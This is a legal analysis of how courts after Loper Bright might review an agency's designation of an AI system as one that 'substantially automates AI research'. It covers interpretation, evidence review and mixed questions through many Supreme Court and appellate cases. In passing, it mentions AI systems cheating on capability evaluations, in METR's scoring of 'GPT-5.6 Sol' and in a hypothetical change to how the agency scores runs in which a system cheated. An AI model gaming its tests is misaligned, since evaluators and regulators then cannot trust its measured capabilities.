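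Justice Gorsuch, a long-standing critic of *Chevron*, wrote the opinion and interpreted "weapon" for himself. He observed that people often use the name of a man-made thing before it is finished, as when an author calls an incomplete manuscript a novel. He then considered a kit sold as "Buy Build Shoot", which contained all the parts of a pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. On these facts, he had little difficulty concluding that the kit was a weapon that a buyer could readily convert.

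The challengers attacked the entire rule and not its application to one product, so the government needed only to show that some kits clearly fell within the statute. Gorsuch left the harder kits for later cases. An AI agency might benefit from the same approach if it issued a general rule on what "substantially automates" means and developers sued at once. It could point to a hypothetical system that does nearly all of a laboratory's research and ask the court to uphold the rule for at least that system. It would lose this advantage when it designated a real system near the threshold.

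*VanDerStok* also bears on whether a bare model counts as a "system". A model that needs tools and computing power before it can do research resembles a weapon parts kit, but Congress expressly covered weapons that "may readily" be converted. The 2023 executive order similarly covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks. The example threshold has no such wording, and a developer that sells only the bare model could fairly argue that a court should not add it.

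### Broadband and small motors

In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide what kind of service a broadband company provides. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a company offering a "telecommunications service" must carry all traffic on fair terms, while one offering an "information service" avoids most such duties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to classify broadband as a telecommunications service to impose net neutrality, a ban on blocking or slowing particular websites. It did so in 2015, reversed itself in 2018 and restored the classification in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 and 2018 decisions under *Chevron*, although they were opposites, because it found each reading reasonable.

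Without *Chevron*, the Sixth Circuit had to decide for itself whether broadband is an information service. Congress had defined an information service as offering a "capability" for, among other things, acquiring and retrieving information by means of telecommunications. The court held that broadband companies offer such a capability and set aside the FCC's order. The engineering of the internet was complicated but mostly undisputed. The parties mainly disagreed about how to describe it in the statute's terms, so the FCC could not rely on deference to its factual findings. The court also gave the FCC's reading little extra weight for the agency's expertise, because the agency had taken both sides of the question.

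*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024) uses an older case about a word of degree, "small", to show what *Chevron* did in practice. A statute let the Department of Energy regulate "small electric motors", and the Department set efficiency standards for motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A trade association of electrical manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small. The motors' horsepower was known, so the dispute was about the meaning of "small". The Fourth Circuit held in 2011 that the statute was ambiguous and the Department's reading reasonable, so the standards survived.

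Bullock, writing a month before *Loper Bright*, argued that without *Chevron* the court would ask whether the best reading covers these motors, and that lawsuits like this one would probably succeed more often. That seems right as a general prediction, but the motor case itself might still have the same outcome, because Congress defined "small" by reference to the size of a motor's frame under a 1987 standard that the trade association had published. A judge today would have to work out which motors engineers built in those frames, and the Department might have the better reading. No such standard exists for "substantially automates AI research," so a developer would have more room to argue.

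In all four cases, the judges could take the technology as given. A developer that wants the same treatment might therefore do well to accept the agency's test results and dispute only what the words require. But that would concede a lot if the results are bad or open to attack. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which makes them harder to take as given than a motor's horsepower.

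### When technical usage is a fact

Sometimes a judge must learn how specialists use a technical word before interpreting it. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), a dispute about the patent on a multiple sclerosis drug. The patent described the active ingredient as having a "molecular weight" of 5 to 9 kilodaltons. The ingredient is a mixture of molecules of different sizes, so its molecular weight is a kind of average, and chemists have at least three ways to calculate it. Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the patent was invalid because it did not specify which method to use.

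The trial judge heard experts and believed Teva's. A graph in the patent had a peak that did not quite match the stated figure, and Teva's expert explained that converting the raw data shifts the peak. The appeals court reconsidered everything from scratch and ruled for Sandoz. The Supreme Court held that it should not have reconsidered everything. Justice Breyer wrote that if a trial judge finds a fact about the science, or about how specialists used a term at the relevant time, an appeals court must accept that finding unless it is clearly wrong. The patent's meaning in light of that fact is still a legal conclusion, which the appeals court reviews afresh.

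The outcome of a case can depend on the second step. When this case returned to the appeals court, the court accepted the expert's explanation of the graph but still held the patent invalid, because the explanation did not establish which average the patent referred to.

In a suit over the example threshold, the agency might find from surveys and testimony that AI laboratories in 2027 used "research" to include the engineering of training runs. *Teva* suggests that a judge could respect this as a finding about usage and then decide for herself whether Congress adopted that usage. But the case concerned appeals courts reviewing trial judges, not courts reviewing agencies. Breyer also distinguished patents from statutes because statutes generally address the public rather than a small group of specialists. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that evidence of how engineers use a word will win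 deference for its reading of the statute.

### Earning Skidmore weight

An agency's interpretation can still persuade a court even when it does not bind it. This principle comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which workers at a meatpacking plant claimed overtime pay for the hours they spent on call at night in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that these views did not control courts, but that courts could use them for guidance. Their weight depended on how thoroughly the official had considered the matter, whether his reasoning was valid, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that made them persuasive.

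*Loper Bright* kept this approach and added some detail. An interpretation is especially useful if the agency issued it around the time of enactment and has held to it since, and it may be especially informative where it depends on facts within the agency's expertise. From these factors one can work out what an AI agency should do:

- Publish its reading soon after the law passes, before it has a particular company in view. A definition that first appears in a designation looks like an argument for that designation.
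- Explain the alternatives. If it counts engineering as research, it should describe how laboratories divide the work and which systems each reading would cover.
- Separate the factual premises from the legal conclusion, so that a judge who rejects its reading can still rely on its account of how AI research is done.
- Keep the meaning steady and change the tests. AI benchmarks go out of date within months, and an agency that revises its definition along with them will look inconsistent even if it has good reasons.

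ATF's past practice has both contradicted and supported its readings of statutes. In *Cargill*, it defended a reading that contradicted years of its own letters. In *VanDerStok*, Gorsuch counted ATF's long practice of treating some unfinished gun frames as frames as evidence of what the statute means. In 1944, the Supreme Court refused to defer to a wartime price official on whether a warehouse was a "public utility", partly because his view had hardly "seasoned" into a settled practice. A new AI agency would face the same difficulty with its first designation under a new law, because it would have no past practice to cite.

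It is uncertain how much weight courts will give an agency's view. Bullock considers *Skidmore* deference to be deference in name only, since the agency's view counts only as far as it convinces the court. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, also doubt that a strong version of *Skidmore* will replace *Chevron*. They expect courts to give weight to an agency's early and consistent readings, as they do to other evidence of meaning, but to go little further. Mulvey was lead counsel for one group of the fishing businesses in *Loper Bright*, so he has an interest in a narrow view. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did not take that view. It began with the agency's interpretation and asked whether that interpretation deserved respect under *Skidmore*. Judge Bumatay, dissenting when the full court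 declined to rehear the case, objected that the panel should have looked for the best reading of the statute.

The order of the questions could decide a close case. If an agency's rule says that half of the work hours is "substantial," a judge who begins with the rule will look for something wrong with it and may find nothing, while one who begins with the word itself has no particular reason to arrive at half. Mulvey and Pepson hope that the Supreme Court's later endorsement of de novo review will keep other appeals courts from making what they consider the Ninth Circuit's mistake. Justice Kagan predicted in her *Loper Bright* dissent that judges who had argued about what is ambiguous would next argue about what "respect" requires, and so far she seems to have been right.

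### Kagan's warning about scientific words

Kagan's larger complaint was that scientists are better able than lawyers to interpret some statutory terms. Federal law has the Food and Drug Administration regulate "biological products", which include proteins. Applying that law requires deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein, and whether it must have a specific, defined sequence. Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident about that, and asked, "What even is an alpha amino acid polymer?" The agency has scientists who can discuss the question and reach a sensible answer, and she thought Congress would prefer that answer to a court's. Her closing prediction that courts would take a commanding role in AI rules applied the same worry to a field where even specialists disagree about terms.

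Chief Justice Roberts answered that judges get enough help with technical questions from the parties, outside groups and the agency. He also said that whether judges lack expertise depends on the field, and that legal interpretation is their field. Justice Gorsuch added in a concurrence that the Court had resolved complex Medicare and clean-water disputes since 2016 without deferring under *Chevron*.

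*Cargill* partly supports Roberts, since the Justices evidently could follow the mechanics of a rifle. But the three dissenters followed the same mechanics and reached the opposite conclusion, so the disagreement was not about engineering. On the example threshold, Roberts's reply seems adequate if the dispute is whether "AI research" includes writing code for a training run, because a judge can learn what that work consists of and then consider what Congress was trying to cover. His reply is less convincing if the dispute is whether to weight tasks by hours or by their effect on progress. The answer then depends on how research bottlenecks work, which experts disagree about, and on how much risk Congress was willing to accept, and a closer reading of the statute will not settle either question.

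### Whether "substantially" has a best meaning

Kagan's objection is stronger when the word is one of degree. She wrote that in her examples Congress had not "in any real-world sense" fixed a single best meaning. Perhaps nothing about the English language or what legislators intended in 2027 makes 50 percent the correct threshold and 45 percent an incorrect one. If so, a judge who picks a figure is making a policy choice, even if the judge calls it interpretation.

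The majority responded that courts must also settle unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency. This shows that judges must reach an answer, but not that the statute already contained one.

A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct senses, and vague if it has one sense with unclear limits. Much of the dispute over the example threshold is about ambiguity: whether research includes engineering, whether the measure is labour or pace, and whether "substantially" means mostly or considerably. A judge can choose among these readings using text, structure and purpose, and one may well be better than the others. But the reading she chooses may still be vague. If she decides that a system must do a large part of the labour of research, a system that does 90 percent clearly qualifies and one that does 2 percent clearly doesn't, but the reading does not settle whether one that does 40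 percent qualifies.

The judge can hold that this system is over or under the line and leave the line's exact position for later cases, as courts do with words like "reasonable". But at 40 percent she would still be making the kind of judgment that Kagan thought Congress would want an agency to make.

The Supreme Court has since addressed another word of degree. Federal environmental law requires a "detailed" statement of a project's effects. In the *Seven County* railway case, as Mulvey and Pepson recount, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the court decides what "detailed" means, but that which details a particular report needs is mostly a matter of fact and agency discretion. Under that approach, a judge would decide that "substantially" means a large part of the labour. The agency could then argue that whether 40 percent is large enough, for this system and this kind of research, is a judgment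 about evidence. The developer would reply that "detailed" governs only how an agency writes its own report, whereas "substantially" determines whether the agency has any power over the developer.

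## Findings of fact about what a system can do

The agency would rather argue about its tests, so its lawyers would tell the judge that whether a system can do a researcher's work is an empirical question that people answer by giving the system research to do and recording what happens. *Loper Bright* left deference to such findings in place. The U.S. Supreme Court noted there that courts of the 1930s often treated an agency's findings of fact as binding if the agency had evidence for them. A judge following that tradition would ask only whether the agency had enough evidence and reasoned sensibly from it.

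The agency's argument holds for much, but not all, of what it calls its findings. A judge cannot learn from the statute how many experiments a model completed. But a finding that a system "can do a researcher's work" depends on an assumption about what that work is, and the agency chose its tests on that assumption.

### Reading the whole record

Courts require less evidence than the word "substantial" suggests. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court described the threshold as "not high". Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration had to decide whether he could do other jobs. Its expert testified that the country had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. She had relied partly on her own surveys of employers, but refused to show them to Biestek's lawyer because they were in confidential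 client files. Six Justices held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony. Courts must consider each case separately, including whether the expert had a good reason for secrecy and whether the testimony had other signs of reliability.

An AI agency has good reason to keep its test problems secret, so it would welcome that ruling. If it published the problems, developers could train on them, and later scores would mean little. But the majority did not decide whether the evidence in Biestek's own case was sufficient, and the three dissenters thought it was not. Justice Gorsuch wrote that, for all anyone could tell, the expert's numbers might have come out of a hat. An agency that offers only a final score and its evaluator's assurance therefore risks having a court find its evidence insufficient. It would do better to explain its methods and let the developer's expert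 inspect the problems under a confidentiality order.

Evidence that looks adequate alone may look weak beside the rest of the record. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951). A company had fired an employee who testified at a Board hearing. The Board's own examiner, who had heard the witnesses, recommended dismissing the complaint, but the Board overruled him and ordered the company to rehire the employee. Some courts had been upholding the Board whenever they found any evidence on its side, regardless of the evidence against it. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress had ended this practice, and that judges assessing the evidence for a finding must also consider "whatever in the record fairly detracts from its weight", including the examiner's rejected report. The appeals court then reconsidered the case, gave the report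 some weight and ruled against the Board.

Frankfurter also wrote that a court may not displace an agency's choice between two fairly conflicting views. If one laboratory measures a system's success rate at 58 percent and another at 62, the agency can accept either figure. But if four laboratories find about 30 percent and one finds 65, an agency that cites only the last will probably lose. It would also have trouble if its own testers concluded that the system fell short and its director designated it anyway without explaining why they were wrong. An agency lost on the evidence in *National Labor Relations Board v. International Broadcasting Co*, where an appeals court read the record as a whole and concluded that the employer clearly had just cause to fire the workers whom the Board was defending.

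If Congress did not require a formal hearing before a designation, courts would apply only the arbitrary-and-capricious test, but this would probably make little difference. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 1984 that the substantial evidence test and the arbitrary-and-capricious test are the same when the question is whether an agency has enough factual support.

### Checking the agency's reasoning

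An agency can have plenty of evidence and still reason badly from it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the repeal of a federal rule that required carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Regulators had dropped the whole requirement in 1981 because most carmakers planned to use automatic belts that owners could detach, and the regulators no longer expected the rule to do much good. The Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the regulators had not explained why they didn't require airbags instead.

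Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooks an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. An agency regulating AI would probably make the second error if it never asked whether the test problems were in the system's training data.

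Five Justices applied the same standard to a complicated technical plan in *Ohio v. EPA*, a day before *Loper Bright*. EPA had set emission limits for industry in 23 states whose pollution drifts into other states, based on the costs of pollution controls across the whole group. Commenters had asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and court orders later removed 12 of them from the plan. The majority thought EPA had not properly answered the question and blocked the plan while the lawsuit continued. Justice Barrett wrote for the four dissenters that EPA's method did not appear to depend on how many states took part.

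Suppose the AI agency sets a pass mark of 60 percent on 100 tasks, then discards 40 of them because they leaked into training data. If it keeps the same pass mark, it must address whether the remaining tasks are harder or easier than the original set. Even a good answer must appear in the designation, because courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by those its lawyers think of later.

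Agencies may also change their methods, and an AI agency will have to as models become too capable for its existing tests. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), a court asks whether the agency changed its existing policy and, if so, whether it showed that it was aware of the change and gave good reasons for it. Two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA had demanded stronger scientific evidence than its guidance had led them to expect. The Justices unanimously rejected most of that complaint, largely because the guidance had never promised that a particular kind of study would be enough. They asked the lower court to reconsider whether it mattered that the FDA had called the companies' marketing plans critical and then not read them.

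An AI agency might decide to keep its guidance vague. That would protect it in court but make it hard for developers to know what they had to comply with. The worst course would be to count runs in which the system cheated as failures in March, clearing one company's system, and then discard such runs in June and designate a rival's system without mentioning the change. The agency could perhaps defend either rule alone, but it would probably lose a challenge to the June designation.

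Even so, winning on these grounds may not help a developer much, because the court usually sends the decision back and the agency can reach the same result with better reasons. Car safety regulators, for example, issued a new requirement a year after *State Farm*. A ruling that the statute doesn't cover the system helps a developer far more.

### Results, inferences and choices of method

Lawyers use "fact" to mean several different things, and courts are similarly imprecise about expertise. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, notes that judges often fail to distinguish an agency's familiarity with its statute, its policy judgment and its scientific competence. In an AI case, it helps to separate raw results, inferences from those results, and choices of method.

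Raw results are the events recorded in the logs, such as the system finishing task 14 in three hours, on its second try, without help. Substantial evidence review, or its equivalent in informal proceedings, fits these findings well. Counting completed tasks takes no special insight, but courts defer to the agency's count because Congress gave it the job of finding the facts, and a judge who repeated the count would mostly duplicate its work.

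The agency might go beyond the logs and infer from 62 successes in 100 test tasks that the system would do about as well on a laboratory's real projects. Courts review factual inferences under the same standard as raw results, but a developer can challenge the inference on more grounds, because the record may support the number without supporting the conclusion. *State Farm* requires a rational connection between the two. The agency's case would be stronger if it had compared test scores with performance on real projects for earlier systems.

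Before it has any results, the agency must choose its test methods, including the pass mark, the number of attempts, the amount of human help allowed and the rule for scoring cheating. Arbitrary-and-capricious review suits these choices because it examines the agency's reasons. Courts have often been lenient in reviewing such choices. In *Citizens Against the Refinery's Effects v. EPA* (1981), the Fourth Circuit upheld a permit for a Virginia oil refinery even though EPA had used one year of test data instead of five. The court accepted this because EPA had approved what it believed to be the best evidence available.

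These choices are partly policy because they determine which mistakes an agency will make. Suppose a court has held that a system must be able to complete 60 percent of a laboratory's research tasks, and the agency tests each system on a random sample of 100. If the agency designates every system that completes at least 60, it will wrongly designate a system whose true rate is 57 percent about three times in ten. If it instead requires 69, a system exactly at the line will rarely reach that number by luck, but the agency will miss a system whose true rate is 65 percent about three times in four. A statistician can calculate these error rates, but choosing between them requires judging whether it is worse to burden a company wrongly or to miss a dangerous system. *Environmental Decisionmaking* makes the same point about pollution, where deciding how much proof to require mixes technical judgments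 with ethical choices.

The Supreme Court has given agencies some freedom to make findings when the science is uncertain. In a 1980 case about benzene, which causes leukaemia, the Court's lead opinion said that regulators don't need anything close to scientific certainty. They may interpret the data cautiously, at the risk of overprotecting workers, if reputable scientific thought supports their assumptions. The workplace safety law in that case allowed regulation based on the "best available evidence". An agency regulating AI would have a weaker claim to the same freedom if its statute had no such wording.

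### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Some inferences are predictions that nobody can check yet, and for these agencies cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had built a permanent storage facility. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) recounts that this was the Court's second reversal in the dispute. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", within its special expertise, and that a court reviewing such a determination "must generally be at its most deferential".

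An AI agency would cite that sentence near the top of its brief. If it predicts that a system which handles two-day tasks could also run a three-month project, it is going beyond what anyone has measured. Elliott (2021), in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, argues that courts should stop relying on the sentence to defer to agencies. He calls it a passing remark that was unnecessary to the Court's decision, and complains that lower courts now cite it to uphold agencies without examining the challengers' arguments. He argues that judges should look harder when the science is unsettled, because policy then plays a larger part in the decision. He also warns that extra deference for science encourages agencies to present policy decisions as scientific ones.

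Elliott clerked for Judge Bazelon, whose court the Justices had reversed, so he isn't a neutral observer. But his argument about policy seems right, and it applies strongly to AI, where the choice of what to extrapolate from can matter more than the data. He also points out that the permanent store still did not exist nearly forty years later, largely because of local opposition, and nuclear expertise was not much help in predicting that.

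The sentence is also narrower than agencies tend to suggest. O'Connor contrasted scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact", so a count of completed tasks gets only ordinary deference. She referred to an agency's special expertise, and a new AI agency may have less of it than the company it regulates. She also relied on the limited purpose of the Commission's assumption and on its being one figure in a table designed to be cautious overall. A prediction about an AI system, by contrast, might be the entire basis for a designation.

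Later courts have limited the case in practice. *State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided 18 days later, shows that an agency must give reasons even when the subject is technical. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected a later nuclear waste decision by the same Commission because the Commission had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a permanent storage site. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Brower v. Evans* (2001), a case about labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". Congress had told the Secretary of Commerce to study whether chasing and netting dolphins to catch tuna was harming dolphin populations. The court held that he could not loosen the labelling rule for lack of evidence of harm before finishing that research.

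Under *Brower*, a court could reject an AI agency's designation of a system if the agency found only that it "could not rule out" that the system had crossed the threshold. Developers reasonably use this approach in their own safety policies, but a statute that covers a system which "substantially automates AI research" appears to require a finding that the system does so. If Congress wants the agency to be able to designate systems when it is uncertain, the statute should say so.

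### A definition inside a pass mark

If the agency designates any system that completes its research tasks at least 50 percent of the time, and the developer argues that the pass mark should have been 80 percent, the agency will call the pass mark a choice of method and ask for deference. It may have a good technical reason for the choice, since a curve fitted to test results usually locates the 50 percent point more precisely than a higher one. That is a reason to measure at 50 percent, but it does not show that a system that fails half the time "automates" the tasks.

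If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right half the time will complete the project unaided about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent reliability per step, it will succeed about once in nine. Neither system is close to automating the work if "automates" means that it runs without people. But suppose a researcher only checks each step and tells the system to try again when it fails. With up to four attempts per step, the 50 percent system gets each step right about 94 percent of the time and completes about half of its projects. This assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely, which is optimistic. If Congress meant that the system does the labour while people supervise, 50 percent may be enough.

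The dispute over the pass mark is therefore largely about whether "automates" allows supervision, which a judge decides de novo. An agency that sets a pass mark without discussing that question has still answered it, but has lost its chance of Skidmore weight because it gave the judge no reasoning that could persuade her.

The benzene case shows how this can happen. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, under a policy that treated no level of exposure to a cancer-causing chemical as safe. That policy looked like a medical judgment, but the U.S. Supreme Court concluded in the lead opinion that Congress had aimed to eliminate significant harm, not to ensure absolute safety. The agency therefore had to find a significant risk before it could tighten the limit, and it had not. The same opinion's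 generous remarks about uncertain science apply to how an agency proves a significant risk, and they did not excuse the agency from finding one.

The D.C. Circuit found a similar problem in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). The Service had to predict how many endangered right whales would die in fishing gear. Where the data were uncertain, it chose pessimistic assumptions because it believed the law required it to give whales the benefit of the doubt. The court held that the Endangered Species Act concerns "likely" outcomes, not worst-case ones. The Service had built a legal rule into its population model, and the court did not owe that rule the deference due to a scientific judgment.

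To tell whether a pass mark reflects a testing method or a reading of the statute, a judge could ask the agency why it chose that mark. The agency is describing a method if it says that a lower mark would have needed more test runs than it could afford, but it is interpreting the statute if it says that people still supervise automated work, even if it supports that answer with statistics.

The agency can fairly object that every pass mark implies some view of what the statute covers, so if an implied view were enough to make the choice a legal one, judges would set every scoring rule. But a statute's words usually exclude some pass marks without selecting one. A judge might hold that "automates" requires the system to work unsupervised, and that 50 percent is therefore too low. She would still have no legal basis for preferring 85 percent to 80, and if the agency has sensibly explained why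 it chose 80, she should uphold that choice.

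## Mixed questions: whether legal or factual work dominates

A judge can settle what "automates" means and accept every test result without deciding the case. Suppose she has held that a system "substantially automates AI research" when it does a large part of the labour without supervision. Even if everyone agrees that the system writes nearly all of a laboratory's code, runs most of its experiments and chooses almost none of its research topics, someone must still decide whether that is a large part of the labour.

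The usual definition of such a mixed question comes from a footnote in *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), in which Black workers challenged the seniority system at an Alabama railway-car factory. The footnote left open how appeals courts should review mixed questions. The Supreme Court did not need to decide that, because it treated whether the seniority system was intentionally discriminatory as a purely factual question.

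### The surgeon and the bankruptcy claim

The Court set out a general method 36 years later, in *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). Lakeridge had gone bankrupt owing more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its own parent company. U.S. Bank rejected Lakeridge's reorganisation plan. A bankruptcy court could still approve the plan, but only if another group of creditors who stood to lose by it agreed, and the agreement of an "insider" did not count. The parent company was plainly an insider, so one of its board members sold the parent's claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, who agreed to the plan. U.S. Bank objected that Rabkin was an insider too, because he and the board member were romantically involved and the sale was not at arm's length.

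The bankruptcy judge found that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment, and that the couple lived apart and kept their finances separate. He concluded that Rabkin was not an insider. The Supreme Court considered only how closely an appeals court should review that conclusion.

Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, divided the bankruptcy judge's decision into parts. An appeals court decides for itself which legal test defines an insider. It reviews the basic facts, such as who did what and why, for clear error, which means that it overturns a finding only if it is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake. For the remaining step, applying the test to the facts, the standard depends on whether the work is mainly legal or mainly factual:

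- If applying the law means developing further legal principles that will help to decide other cases, appeals courts should typically review the result de novo.
- If it means weighing evidence, judging witnesses and dealing with facts that "utterly resist generalization", they should usually defer.

Under the lower courts' test, the mixed question was whether Rabkin and the parent company had dealt with each other as strangers would. Kagan thought this was about as factual as a mixed question can get. Courts had used the phrase "arm's length" for decades without needing to elaborate, so fresh review by an appeals court would give other judges little guidance, and the Court therefore required deference.

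Justice Sotomayor wrote a concurrence, joined by three other Justices, that is important for the example threshold. She pointed out that the standard of review depends on the legal test. If the right test compared Rabkin with the insiders Congress listed, such as relatives of a company's officers, applying it might take more legal work, and she might favour a different standard of review.

The same is true of "substantially". If a judge reads it to mean more than half of the labour hours, the remaining work is mostly counting hours. If she reads it to mean enough automation to make human oversight of research difficult, someone must still decide how much difficulty is enough. A developer that persuades the judge to adopt a precise definition may therefore lose de novo review of whether its system meets it, but would probably still want that definition if it were strict enough.

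### Questions of law for one purpose only

Two immigration cases seem at first to help developers. In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two men whom the government had ordered removed for drug crimes asked the immigration authorities to reopen their cases long after the deadline. The authorities refused because the men had not pursued their rights diligently enough. Congress had barred courts from reviewing such orders except on constitutional claims or "questions of law", and the appeals court concluded that it could not review diligence because it was a question of fact. The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. It held that "questions of law" in that statute includes applying a legal standard to settled facts, partly because courts presume that Congress wants executive action to be reviewable.

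*Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) extended this to a question that depends much more on facts. An immigration judge may cancel a person's removal if it would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to certain close relatives, such as a child who is a US citizen. Situ Wilkinson had a young American son with severe asthma. The immigration judge found the hardship insufficient, and the appeals court thought it could not review that conclusion. Six Justices held that it could, because whether the established facts amounted to such hardship was a mixed question and therefore a question of law under the statute. Courts still could not review the underlying facts, such as how ill the boy was.

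The immigration cases treated applying a standard to settled facts as a question of law, but only in deciding whether a court could hear the question at all. They therefore do not support the argument a developer might make that the judge must decide such a question herself under section 706 of the APA, which has courts decide "all relevant questions of law". As Dalmat notes, the Court wrote in *Wilkinson* that a mixed question which immerses a court in facts calls for more deferential review. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Guerrero-Lasprilla*, did not think mixed questions were questions of law even for deciding whether a court could hear them. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, quotes his view that historical practice was against treating them that way.

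The distinction would matter if Congress wrote an AI statute that allowed lawsuits over designations only on questions of law. A developer that disputed only how the threshold applied to its system could probably get into court by citing *Guerrero-Lasprilla*, but might then lose because the judge deferred to the agency.

### Veterans and asylum seekers

*Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) applied the distinction between legal and factual work to a government agency's decision. When a veteran claims disability benefits and the evidence for and against is in "approximate balance", the Department of Veterans Affairs must decide for the veteran. A specialised court reviews the Department's legal conclusions de novo and its factual findings for clear error, as Fed Circuit Blog explains. Two veterans who had sought benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder argued that the court should review de novo whether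 their evidence was in balance. According to SCOTUSblog's *Bufkin v. Collins*, the Justices held 7–2 that this question is predominantly factual, so the court reviews it only for clear error.

Justice Thomas reasoned that officials decide whether evidence is in balance by weighing each item and comparing the two sides, as fact-finders ordinarily do. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She thought Congress had specifically told the specialised court to check how the Department applied the rule, and that the majority had left that instruction without effect.

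An AI agency would compare its weighing of conflicting test results to the Department's weighing of medical evidence. The comparison works if the parties disagree about which laboratory's tests to believe. It is weaker if they accept the same tests, because "approximate balance" describes the state of the evidence, while "substantially automates" describes what a system does.

The most helpful decision for the agency is the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (4 March 2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman in El Salvador had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. He moved several times within the country, but men kept finding and threatening him, and one assaulted him. The immigration judge believed all of this but denied asylum. Under the local appeals court's precedents, death threats amount to past persecution only if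 they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm, and Urias-Orellana had offered no medical or psychological evidence of that.

Nobody disputed the facts, so the case presented an unusually clear example of a mixed question. Appeals courts had disagreed about how to review such decisions. Five reviewed the entire persecution decision for substantial evidence, while six said they reviewed the facts with deference and the legal conclusions de novo, although those six did not always separate the two. Justice Jackson wrote that courts must use substantial evidence review for the whole decision, including the application of the statute to undisputed facts. An asylum seeker therefore wins only if the evidence would compel any reasonable person to disagree with the agency.

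Jackson relied mostly on the history of the immigration statute. The Court had already deferred to the agency's whole decision in *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), and four years later Congress enacted language that closely tracked that opinion, in a law that generally restricted judicial review. She also thought deference made sense because persecution decisions depend mainly on what happened to the applicant. She did not accept that Congress had excluded mixed questions by requiring deference only to "findings of fact".

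Urias-Orellana had also argued that *Loper Bright* required de novo review. The Court declined to address this, noting that *Loper Bright* does not apply when a statute requires deference. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, concludes in *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* that another case will have to settle how *Loper Bright* affects mixed questions in general.

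An AI agency that operates only under the APA therefore cannot claim deference just by citing *Urias-Orellana*. Its lawyers would stress that the provision in the 1992 case gave deference to findings of fact in fairly ordinary terms, and that the Court still extended that deference to the application of the law. The developer would answer that Congress then enacted the Court's approach in a new statute, and that it has done nothing similar for AI. On the present cases the developer has the better argument, although the agency's argument shows that "findings" can cover more than raw events.

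### An agency is not a trial judge

*Lakeridge* divided work between two courts, and some of its reasoning doesn't transfer to an agency. Kagan wanted to leave the arm's-length question with the bankruptcy judge because that judge had heard the witnesses and knew the record best. An official who signs a designation may not have watched any test runs and may have read only a summary, which a reviewing judge can also read. The agency's claim to deference would then have to rest on its staff's expertise or on the authority Congress gave it.

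Agencies also make policy, which bankruptcy judges generally do not. If a system does 40 percent of the research labour, whether an agency calls that substantial may depend on how much risk the public should bear, which is neither a legal principle nor a fact about the system. A method that sorts work into legal and factual has no obvious place for that choice.

Bressman (2024) argues in *The Ordinary Questions Doctrine* that *Loper Bright* gave judges no direction on which questions count as questions of law, and that judges make a policy choice when they sort them. Before *Chevron*, scholars worried that courts decided mixed questions themselves when they wanted to and otherwise left them to agencies. To make the choice less arbitrary, Bressman wants judges to hesitate to treat a question as legal if answering it means second-guessing an agency's data and methods, the facts it has found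 through experience, the factors it considered relevant, or its choice among policies. Under her approach, a court should not decide for itself whether a nasal spray for opioid overdoses is "safe" and "effective" for sale without a prescription, because the answer depends on how the Food and Drug Administration assesses the risks and how much risk it will tolerate.

A developer would again object that "substantially automates" sets the limits of the agency's power. Bressman writes that almost every question under a broad statutory term can be understood that way, so the objection would turn nearly all of them into questions of law. But an agency could bring a dispute about meaning within her approach by attaching a study to its interpretation, so a judge would have to check whether the study actually informed the agency's answer.

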